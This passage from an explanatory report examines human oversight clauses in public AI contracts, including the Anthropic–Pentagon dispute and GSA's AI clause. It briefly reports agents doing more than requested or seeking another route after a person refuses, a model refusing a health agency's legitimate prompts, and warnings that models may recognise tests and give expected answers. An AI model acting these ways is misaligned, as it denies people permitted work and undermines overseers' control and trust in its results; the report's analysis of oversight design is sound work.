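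Small payments would still need some supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people "over the loop", who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. They can oversee large volumes of payments but notice harm to individuals late, so this arrangement suits payments that the agency can still recover.

Another option is to have people approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give people more information than the single-line commands they approve in most products. However, participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents sometimes did more than requested while staying within their permissions. A plan should therefore state the recipients and the maximum total, and the agent should have to ask again before adding a recipient or exceeding that total.

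Software can also approve some requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and automated review they can't inspect. It also cites a test in which automated systems missed some actions they should have caught. Automated review is useful for sorting routine requests, but it's a poor substitute for a person when money can't be recovered.

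The contract should cover four details that affect whether approval points work:

- The prompt describes the effect of the action, such as "Pay €640 to an account changed yesterday", and states how long the agency can cancel it.
- Users can't choose "always allow" for actions that nobody can undo.
- When a person refuses an action, the agent stops that task. Many agents are designed to look for another way to reach the same goal.
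- The log records who approved each action, what the prompt showed them and how long they took.

### The EU duty on automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the Act names only automation bias, and they criticise it for giving the provider the duty to make overseers aware of that bias. The provider controls some causes of automation bias, such as the design of the screen, but others, such as tiredness, workload and whether people are held accountable for their decisions, depend mostly on the deployer.

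A provider could try to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so measures against the bias have to work. They also think deployers share the duty, since Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support. Their reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a seller's lawyer could reply that the text requires only awareness of the bias. A buyer can avoid the dispute by writing specific measures into the contract, such as hidden flags and seeded cases.

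A breach would also be hard to prove. A single wrong decision rarely shows that someone relied too much on a machine, and the right answer may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. At the benefits agency, an expert would learn a lot from a log showing that someone confirmed 40 flags in 20 minutes, and even more from a year of results from seeded cases with known answers.

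The duty could also lead sellers to encourage too much distrust. Because the Act names only the tendency to trust machines, a provider may find it safest to design a system that encourages people to reject its outputs. Suppose a prominent warning raised *r* from 0.6 to 0.7 but *w* from 0.1 to 0.5. The agency would refuse about 50 fewer honest claimants and miss 36 more frauds. It might accept that trade, but it would need both figures to decide, and it could not work out either from a seller's report that said only that caseworkers now confirm fewer flags.

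Some systems may escape the awareness duty because the provider makes the initial assessment of whether its product is exempt from the high-risk rules. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on exempt tools too. They also argue that a deployer can meet the duty and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if its staff rely heavily on the system's score when they decide, as the banks did in the SCHUFA case.

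## Oversight conditions that sellers place on buyers

An oversight clause can also bind the buyer. Several AI developers forbid customers to use their models for certain decisions unless a person reviews the result. The condition usually appears in a usage policy that the contract incorporates by reference, so a buyer who reads only the main agreement can easily miss it.

### What the usage policies require

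OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, credit, medical care and essential government services. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if nobody supervises them, and gives social welfare as one example. Anthropic's September 2025 policy covers advice and decisions that reach consumers in fields such as law, health care and insurance. Before these become final, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision".

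These differences in wording could matter to the benefits agency. Suppose it replaced its screening tool with one built on a large language model, and caseworkers still reviewed only the flagged claims while the other 9,415 a month were approved without review. Google's wording would probably allow this, because paying a claim doesn't harm the claimant. OpenAI's wording isn't limited to harmful decisions, so a strict reader could object that the agency was automating high-stakes decisions. The agency should ask the seller to confirm in writing that automatic approval is allowed.

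None of these rules defines how careful the review has to be. A caseworker who confirms 40 flags in 20 minutes has arguably reviewed them all, and the developer would rarely find out how quickly it was done. If an unreviewed decision harms a claimant, the developer can still cite the customer's breach of the condition in its defence.

A reseller's terms often include the developer's policy, which the developer may change during the contract. The buyer should attach the current version to the contract, require notice of changes, and reserve the right to end the contract without penalty if a change forbids a use it is paying for.

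### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

In 2026 a condition of this kind led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

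The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

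Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That amounts to requiring human oversight until the product improves. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A human reviewer might catch some of the excess collection but would not close the gap in the law. The weapons restriction is therefore much closer to an oversight clause than the surveillance restriction, which is mainly a ban on a use.

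The department's main objection was to a company having a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had described an exception process that would have required the department to call the company in real time for permission. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is right, though, the department had good reason to reject that process, because a military operation can't depend on reaching a supplier for permission.

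### What the government did

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence contracts. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the product endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

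Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the department issued formal designations under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

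The Justice Department later described the effects of one designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. It told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing during a conflict.

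On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, and held that a seller doesn't become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

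The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system so as to disrupt its use, and doesn't require an adversary. The majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted on the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its opinions about regulation.

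Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. In one, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a military use, but there was no evidence that the company tried to stop it, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

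The health agency's problem and the operational dispute involved different kinds of restriction. A refusal that comes from training or a filter can interrupt someone's work without warning, whereas a contract term leaves the software running and the parties can argue over the term. A buyer should ask the seller to list built-in refusals and contractual restrictions separately. During acceptance testing, the buyer should also check for refusals by running its own real tasks, especially those that could look suspicious out of context.

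Together, the rulings let the department keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. Lin had blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that the law was meant for different threats.

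### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic and published some of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A few days later, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

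OpenAI's weapons term takes its standard from the government's rules, while Anthropic's prohibition would have applied whatever those rules allowed. OpenAI's term would therefore weaken if the department relaxed its policy, although OpenAI argued that the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing. OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its own safety software and supply the models only through the cloud, which gives it some technical means of enforcement. Before anyone could see how the safeguards worked in practice, Amodei, who runs a rival company, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the California ruling.

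Less is public about other sellers' conditions. In February, the press reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. According to that report, Google's contract states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The oversight term records what the parties intend, but it is hard to see how Google could enforce it.

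### The "any lawful Government purpose" term

GSA's March draft would have brought a similar rule into civilian purchasing. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or model developer's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any of those policies that conflicted with it.

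A seller's rule requiring human review would have had little force under these terms. If a federal benefits office had wanted a language model to deny claims without a caseworker, and this was lawful, the seller could not have relied on its usage policy to object. The office would still have had to follow the White House memorandum on high-impact AI, which requires human oversight, but the government enforces that memorandum on itself.

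The draft did not require the contractor to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The contractor would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the office's requests, but could have left in place a refusal that the model had learned. The wording was awkward because a learned refusal might still have breached the ban, even though the contractor had no duty to remove it.

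The parties could revise the paragraph containing the licence for a particular order, so a seller could still have asked the agency to restore its human-review condition.

In June, GSA dropped the licence that contained the ban on refusals. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes that some industry groups requested, so it would be surprising if GSA had restored either the licence or the ban in October. The government's power to suspend use of a model doesn't let it use the model in a way the seller forbids. An agency that needs such a use should get the seller's permission in the order.

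The agency should also ask for notice when a model starts to refuse more requests. The seven-day notice in GSA's clause covers loosened guardrails, but it seems to cover tightened ones only if they make the model perform worse. Hegseth's January order calls for an "any lawful use" term in defence contracts, regardless of what GSA's clause contains.

### The case for leaving the decision to governments

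The argument that governments should decide how much human judgement a use needs has three main premises:

- Officials answer to voters and courts for how the state uses force or withholds benefits, and a company's executives do not.
- Laws and the government's own directives already limit what officials may do without human judgement.
- An agency has to know in advance that its systems will carry out lawful instructions.

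The premise about accountability is hard to dispute, but it supports the government's right to decide its own actions, not a right to a particular company's help.

The premise about existing limits is weaker. The defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. The department can also rewrite the directive, so a seller who relies on it is trusting future officials as well as present ones.

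The D.C. Circuit's majority found the need for predictability persuasive, worrying about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Unpredictability is a strong objection to hidden refusals and case-by-case permission, but a much weaker one to a prohibition that both sides understood before they signed, because the agency can plan around it or buy something else.

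Unpredictability can also be an argument for the seller's condition. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If they are right, that is a reason to keep a person in control of any weapon that uses the model.

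### The case for letting sellers set conditions

The opposing argument is that a developer knows how reliable its product is from training and testing it, and that the product can't safely handle some uses unless a person checks its work. On this view, since a company may ordinarily decline a sale, it may also decline to supply the product for those uses.

Developers know a lot about how their models fail, but not everything that matters. The California ruling notes that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests. The buyer may therefore know more than the seller about how the model performs on military tasks. A seller who claims a product isn't reliable enough should be willing to show the test results behind the claim and to reconsider if the buyer's results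 are better.

The seller may also have reasons besides reliability. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company can refuse a sale because of its values too, but then better test results won't settle the disagreement, and its knowledge of the product gives it no special authority.

Before a contract exists, the seller's best argument for its conditions is that the buyer can decline them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The argument is weaker if only one company makes a suitable product, or if the seller adds a condition after an agency has built its work around the seller's model.

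These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. A seller's condition sets only a minimum, so an agency can always add more human review. The arguments conflict only when the agency wants less review than the seller will accept. If that happens before signing, the parties can decline the deal. The government's further step of punishing the company across the rest of its business is harder to justify, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

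Disagreements are harder to resolve after signing, so the contract should define "human review", forbid the seller to require its permission for individual decisions, and give the agency time to move to another product if the two can't agree. If the seller's concern is reliability, the parties can name a test and a date for reconsidering the condition. For the benefits agency, a sensible condition would require a caseworker to review every decision to refuse or suspend a payment, but let the system approve claims on its own.

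## Checking and enforcing the duty

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers reject only a fifth of the wrong flags, so that about 400 honest claimants a month lose their payments. The contract requires a system that people can "effectively" oversee. The agency thinks the seller never delivered one and wants its money back.

In most legal systems, whoever alleges a breach has to prove it. The agency would need to show what effective oversight required, how the system fell short, and that this caused the wrongful refusals. The seller would answer, perhaps correctly, that the reject button works, that the manual warns about automation bias, and that the caseworkers had too many files. If the judge can't tell whether the screen or the workload caused the refusals, the agency loses.

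Vague wording therefore usually leaves the risk with the buyer, but it can favour a buyer with enough power. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that officials with a political agenda could put pressure on vendors by broadly interpreting the final GSA clause's terms on accuracy and objectivity. A federal agency that can suspend a model at any time doesn't have to prove what "objectivity" means, but a town council with only one possible supplier lacks that leverage.

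### Duties of result and duties of effort

A duty of result is a promise of a particular outcome, such as "rejecting a flag cancels the suspension in every connected system". The agency can prove a breach by rejecting a flag and checking whether the payment goes out. A duty of effort is a promise to try, such as "the seller will use reasonable efforts to help caseworkers recognise wrong flags". To prove a breach of this duty, the agency has to show what a reasonable seller would have done, probably with an expert witness.

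Under clause 5.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the seller must work to a high professional standard, which is mostly about effort. The seller must also ensure a result, which is that the product is fit for any purpose written into Item 15 of the contract details. This second duty is useful for oversight because the purpose can include it. A tool that nobody can check might still be fit for "screening claims for fraud", but it probably isn't fit for "helping caseworkers decide which claims to investigate, with a caseworker able to identify and reject wrong flags".

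GSA twice changed the kind of duty it imposed for truthfulness. Its March draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was truthful. The June draft dropped that qualifier, as Jenner & Block noted, and the final text requires "reasonable efforts". The March draft's oversight paragraph had no such qualifier, so the contractor's duty to provide "a means" of human oversight was a duty of result, though a single button could arguably have satisfied it.

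The European model clause also sounds like a duty of result, because the seller "ensures" that people can effectively oversee the system. Sanchez-Graells calls the clause "highly qualified", since the oversight only has to be proportionate to the system's risks and the annex for listing the measures is blank. If the parties don't define the required result, the clause is about as hard to enforce as a promise to try.

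A sensible contract would impose duties of result for whatever the seller controls, such as the override, the stop control, the logs and the disclosure of error rates. Duties of effort suit things that neither side controls, such as noticing a new kind of fraud. Sellers may prefer a specific list to a general duty, because they then have to do only what is on the list. The buyer can include both and state that the list doesn't limit the general duty.

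The parties can measure how often caseworkers catch the system's mistakes, but this rate fits neither category well because it depends on both the seller's screen and the agency's staff.

### An acceptance test with planted errors

The agency could run a test with 250 old claims that the tool flagged and investigators have since resolved, 200 honest and 50 fraudulent. After the seller trains them, the agency's own caseworkers would review the claims on the delivered screen, with the usual half-hour for each. The tool would pass if the caseworkers rejected at least 84% of the wrong flags and confirmed at least 90% of the right ones. At those rates, about half the agency's refusals would be correct, and the tool could not pass if caseworkers simply rejected every flag.

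The test would take 125 hours, or about nine working days for each of two caseworkers. Using only 20 wrong flags would be quicker but less precise. If the caseworkers rejected 17 of them, the score would be 85% and the tool would pass, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, would run from about 62% to 97%. In live use, that range could mean about 15 to 190 wrongful refusals a month.

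A team that would catch only 70% of errors in the long run has about an 11% chance of catching 17 or more out of 20. A team that would catch 90% has about a 13% chance of failing. With 170 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 79% to 90%, or roughly 50 to 100 wrongful refusals a month. The contract should therefore fix the number of cases as well as the pass mark. It could also require another 100 cases if the score is within a few points of the pass mark.

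The seller may object that the score depends on people it didn't hire. One answer is to have the same caseworkers review a similar set of files using only the documents, without the tool's screen. If they judge 90% of the honest claims correctly that way but only 85% with the screen, the screen may be making their judgment worse. This comparison takes many files, though. Even with 200 honest claims in each set, a measured gap of five points is consistent with a true gap of more than 11 points or with no gap at all, so a comparison of that size can identify only a very bad screen.

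Larger samples don't solve every problem with the test. If two caseworkers each review 100 wrong flags, the agency learns a lot about those two people and less about whoever replaces them. The caseworkers also know it is a trial, so they are probably more careful than they will be in routine work. Somebody has already found the kinds of errors planted in the test, and the tool may make others that nobody has noticed.

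At GSA's listening session in July, which Alston & Bird (2026) summarised, commenters warned that language models may recognise a test and give the answers that evaluators expect. Planting the test cases among live ones makes them harder for both the model and the caseworkers to recognise. Passing the test at acceptance is evidence only about the first month, so the contract should allow the agency to repeat the test after any major change and should specify what happens if the system fails.

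### Standards a contract could cite

A published standard would save each buyer from inventing its own requirements, and the European clauses are written on the assumption that standards will eventually supply much of the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been preparing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft in late 2025, so a buyer should check its status before naming it in a contract. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard is presumed under the AI Act to comply with the duties the standard covers.

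The international bodies ISO and IEC have several relevant documents:

- ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Independent auditors can certify a company against it.
- ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with whether people can control an automated AI system, including how control passes between the machine and a person.
- ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight in particular, was still in development in 2025.

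The Digital Transformation Agency's template includes a clause on compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is useful evidence about the seller's management, but a certified company can still sell an interface on which caseworkers miss half the errors. The buyer should specify the edition of any standard it cites and which party pays for changes when a new edition appears.

Sanchez-Graells is doubtful about relying on standards at all. He argues that the way standards bodies work doesn't ensure high levels of protection, and that some of the goals are very hard to turn into technical requirements. Human oversight seems to be one of those goals. A standard can specify a stop button in detail, but a benefits agency still has to decide for itself how many wrongful refusals to tolerate.

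### Remedies before and after acceptance

Refusing acceptance is the buyer's strongest remedy, because the seller wants to be paid and has to show that the product works. The Digital Transformation Agency's template makes acceptance testing optional, so a buyer in a hurry could delete it. The template's separate right to defer payment isn't marked as optional. In the United States, standard terms for commercial purchases let the government require the seller to repair or replace products that don't conform to the contract. The government has to act within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect, or should have discovered it.

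Sanchez-Graells points out that the European model clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the buyer's ordinary contract. If that contract defines acceptance as "the software runs without crashing", the buyer might have to accept a tool that violates the oversight article and then sue over the breach.

After acceptance, the buyer needs evidence, and an audit is one way to get it. The Australian template requires the seller to permit audits in general, but its term on auditing records about the AI system is optional. The light version of the European clauses has no default terms on audit or corrective action. GSA relies more on its own testing and on documents it can request. In an oversight dispute, the most useful records would be the seller's test results, its list of changes to the product, and other customers' complaints about the same fault.

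The next step is a cure plan, in which the seller sets out how it will fix the problem and by when. The Australian template requires one when there is a "Performance Issue". The agency should make sure this term covers failed oversight tests as well as late delivery and downtime. GSA's June draft set no deadline for fixing problems before termination for cause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested 30 or 60 days. Either period is reasonable for a missing report, but at 400 wrongful refusals a month, the benefits agency would refuse about 800 honest people in 60 days. The agency should therefore be able to suspend the tool while the seller works on the plan. GSA's final clause lets the government do this without first proving a breach.

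A buyer who ends a contract for fault must prove the fault, and even numerical targets don't guarantee that a dispute will be settled quickly. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. The state ended the contract in 2009 because of poor performance, and each side sued the other. In 2012 a trial judge found that IBM had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract, but the state's supreme court decided in 2016 that it had. In 2017 a court ordered IBM to pay about $78 million, after subtracting what the state owed the company. The contract had performance indicators, but the judges disagreed about how much the failures mattered to the contract as a whole. A buyer can reduce that uncertainty by stating in the contract that two failed oversight tests in a row justify termination.

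The Australian template also allows termination for convenience, which doesn't require a breach. This may be the better choice for an agency with weak evidence of a breach, although the agency may have to pay some of the seller's costs.

Damages are the least suitable remedy for poor oversight. They normally compensate the buyer for its own losses, but an agency that wrongly refuses a claim saves money. The claimant suffers the main loss but has no contract with the seller. The agency can recover the cost of appeals and of re-examining old cases, but this may be small compared with the harm. One solution is liquidated damages, a sum that the parties agree in advance for a particular breach. The Australian template has an optional clause for these, but it sits among the terms on delay, so a buyer would need to extend it to failed oversight tests. The parties must also be able to justify the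 sum, because courts in many countries can refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion.

GSA's drafts made contractors liable for the cost of decommissioning a system but did not tie this liability to oversight. In the March draft, contractors were liable only if the agency terminated the contract because they failed to comply with the "unbiased AI principles", a set of rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. Will reports that the final clause caps the liability at 25% of the affected order's value.

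A seller may try to remove all these remedies through its standard terms, for example by disclaiming responsibility for wrong outputs. Under the Australian template, terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree" are unenforceable. GSA's final clause overrides click-through terms that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### Why a reseller may be unable to bind the developer

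Suppose the agency buys its letter-writing assistant from a firm with 12 employees, which builds on a large developer's model. The agency's contract requires 90 days' notice of changes and access to the model's test results. To meet these terms, the firm needs the same promises from the developer. But the firm is one of many thousands of customers, and the developer offers everyone the same terms. The firm can refuse the agency's contract, or sign it without any assurance that the developer will provide the notice and test results.

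If the firm signs and the developer then changes the model without notice, the firm is in breach. The agency can claim against the firm, but a company that small may not be able to pay, and the agency normally has no claim against the developer.

GSA's June draft tried to cover the whole supply chain by assigning duties to four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that some of these companies might not be party to the main contract. A contractor could show due diligence by imposing the terms on them or by getting a signed statement that they had complied. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither option was practical because major model providers do not negotiate their terms or issue such statements for individual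 contracts.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer may not know that the contractor exists. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called it unworkable to flow contract terms down to these developers.

Palantir and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about who should be responsible (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Nvidia, which publishes open models, objected to putting duties on a publisher that never receives government data. Both objections have merit, but if GSA had accepted them in full, nobody would have been responsible for a bad open model in a government product. The company that chose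 the model for the job is the best one to hold responsible. It can't change how the model was trained, but it can test the finished product, add a reject button and pick a different model.

The final clause comes fairly close to that. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing it and must use best efforts to vet subcontractors. The clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That would include a developer that runs its model on its own servers for the contractor, but not one that only publishes the model. The contractor can show compliance with flow-down clauses, statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. The 12-person firm still can't make a developer sign anything, so the buyer may receive records of careful checks but no commitment from the company that controls the model.

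A buyer can ask the developer for a short direct agreement covering the few promises that matter most, such as notice of retirement. A large agency might get one, but a small agency probably won't. The coalition made a better suggestion, that GSA itself negotiate terms with the main developers and publish a list of those that accept. GSA has far more bargaining power than any reseller, and it would need to negotiate only once with each developer.

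Australian buyers should also check whether the contract excludes proportionate liability laws, under which a court can reduce what one company owes because another shares responsibility for the loss. A seller could use these laws to blame the model's developer for most of a failure. The template excludes them, which helps the buyer recover the full loss from the seller.

### What industry objected to and what GSA changed

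Most objections to the GSA drafts were based on contractors' lack of control over other companies' models. The table compares some of the objections to the June draft with the final text.

| Objection to the June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|
| Contractors can't impose terms on model developers | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| No language model can be truthful every time | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
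| Reporting "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours would include trivial lapses | 72-hour notice only of material violations |
| The cap on decommissioning costs was left blank for each contract | A fixed cap of 25% of the affected order |
| The clause could cover AI that contractors use only internally | Excluded, unless the government receives or accesses the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise |

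The narrower reporting duty is probably an improvement, since a contracting officer who receives 50 notices about late paperwork may miss an important one. The change to "reasonable efforts" on accuracy is also fair, because every contractor would have immediately breached a promise of perfect truthfulness. But measured error rates now matter more, since an agency can no longer treat a wrong answer as a breach in itself.

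The June draft restricted the contractor's staff from viewing government data, including the model's outputs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a consultant who uses a model to prepare a report has to read what it produces. The draft didn't make clear whether people could review outputs for safety or accuracy, even at the government's request. According to Will, the final clause gives support, security and maintenance providers access to the data, but only as far as they need it to perform the contract. An agency that wants the seller's staff to check outputs should include that work in the contract.

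Some speakers at the listening session wanted a stricter clause. They argued that summaries of a model's intermediate steps could give a false sense of security and that access to the unsummarised reasoning would be better. GSA kept the summaries. Few caseworkers would have time to read pages of raw reasoning, but someone investigating a serious mistake might, so an agency could ask for the full record to be available on request.

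Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable but cautious. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said that several areas could still keep technology companies out of the public market.

### Public buyers as regulators

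Sanchez-Graells objects to the whole approach, which he calls "regulation by contract". When a legislature leaves the details to model clauses, each public buyer has to decide what adequate oversight, accuracy or transparency means. That is a regulator's job, and most buyers don't have the staff for it, so they will copy whatever standard exists or ask bidders to propose the requirements. Either way, the buyer becomes a "rule-taker", and the companies the rules are supposed to control have a large part in writing them.

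He thinks only a few well-resourced buyers could complete the blank annexes properly, and those buyers would probably have written similar terms anyway. For everyone else, the clauses may create complacency, because a contract with an article headed "human oversight" looks as though somebody has dealt with oversight. He also worries that buyers could choose the light version of the European clauses to avoid the stricter duties. He proposes instead an independent authority that would approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

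The case for independent checks is strong because the benefits agency's managers have little reason to prove that the oversight doesn't work. Doing so would expose their own mistake along with the seller's. The agency chose the tool, announced the savings and pays less when the tool wrongly refuses someone.

Defenders of contract terms can reply that, without them, many purchases would realistically carry no oversight duty. An authority that had to approve every purchase might also take months to approve even a simple system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

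A central body such as GSA or Australia's Digital Transformation Agency could also partly make up for buyers' lack of skill by writing acceptance tests for common kinds of system and letting hundreds of smaller buyers use them. These tests would supply some of the worked-out options that Sanchez-Graells wants for the annexes.

These replies do much less to answer the objection about independence, because a shared test doesn't help if the agency chooses not to run it. A modest remedy would be to have an outside auditor run the test and to publish the results, so that claimants' advisers and other buyers can see them. For systems that can take away someone's income, there is a good case for also requiring independent approval before use. For most other purchases, this approval would probably cost more than it was worth.

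### What is known about real contracts

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI contracts contain a human oversight clause. No public register lists the contracts that use the European or Australian clauses. In its study of three US states, the Federation of American Scientists found mostly boilerplate and didn't count oversight terms separately. GSA's clause should soon be the most widespread, because it is mandatory where it applies. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November 2026 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies buy commercial products. It is too early to know how officials will enforce the clause.

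Studies of local government suggest that many purchases never reach the stage where someone could negotiate such a clause. In a 2025 study, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. They found that some AI tools reached city staff through routes that avoid a formal tender, such as small purchases and free trials. A model clause has no effect when an employee starts using a tool by clicking to accept the vendor's terms.

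Older research found that governments often lacked the records they would need to show a breach of contract. In 2018 Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman reported on 42 public-records requests they had made in 23 states about six kinds of predictive algorithm. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. In many cases the government had never obtained that information from the seller. Contracts may have improved since then.

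Auditors have examined oversight more closely than courts have. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The problems included inadequate control over performance and possible bias. The audit assessed the public bodies and did not examine whether sellers had kept their promises.

No published judgment or audit appears to have determined whether a seller met a human oversight term in an AI contract. The clauses are new, buyers rarely measure oversight, and parties often settle disputes privately, so the lack of published findings does not show that sellers comply.

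The nearest example of a remedy in practice involved a seller's own use of AI. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte had used a language model in preparing the report, which was about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department had already accepted and published it when Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors.
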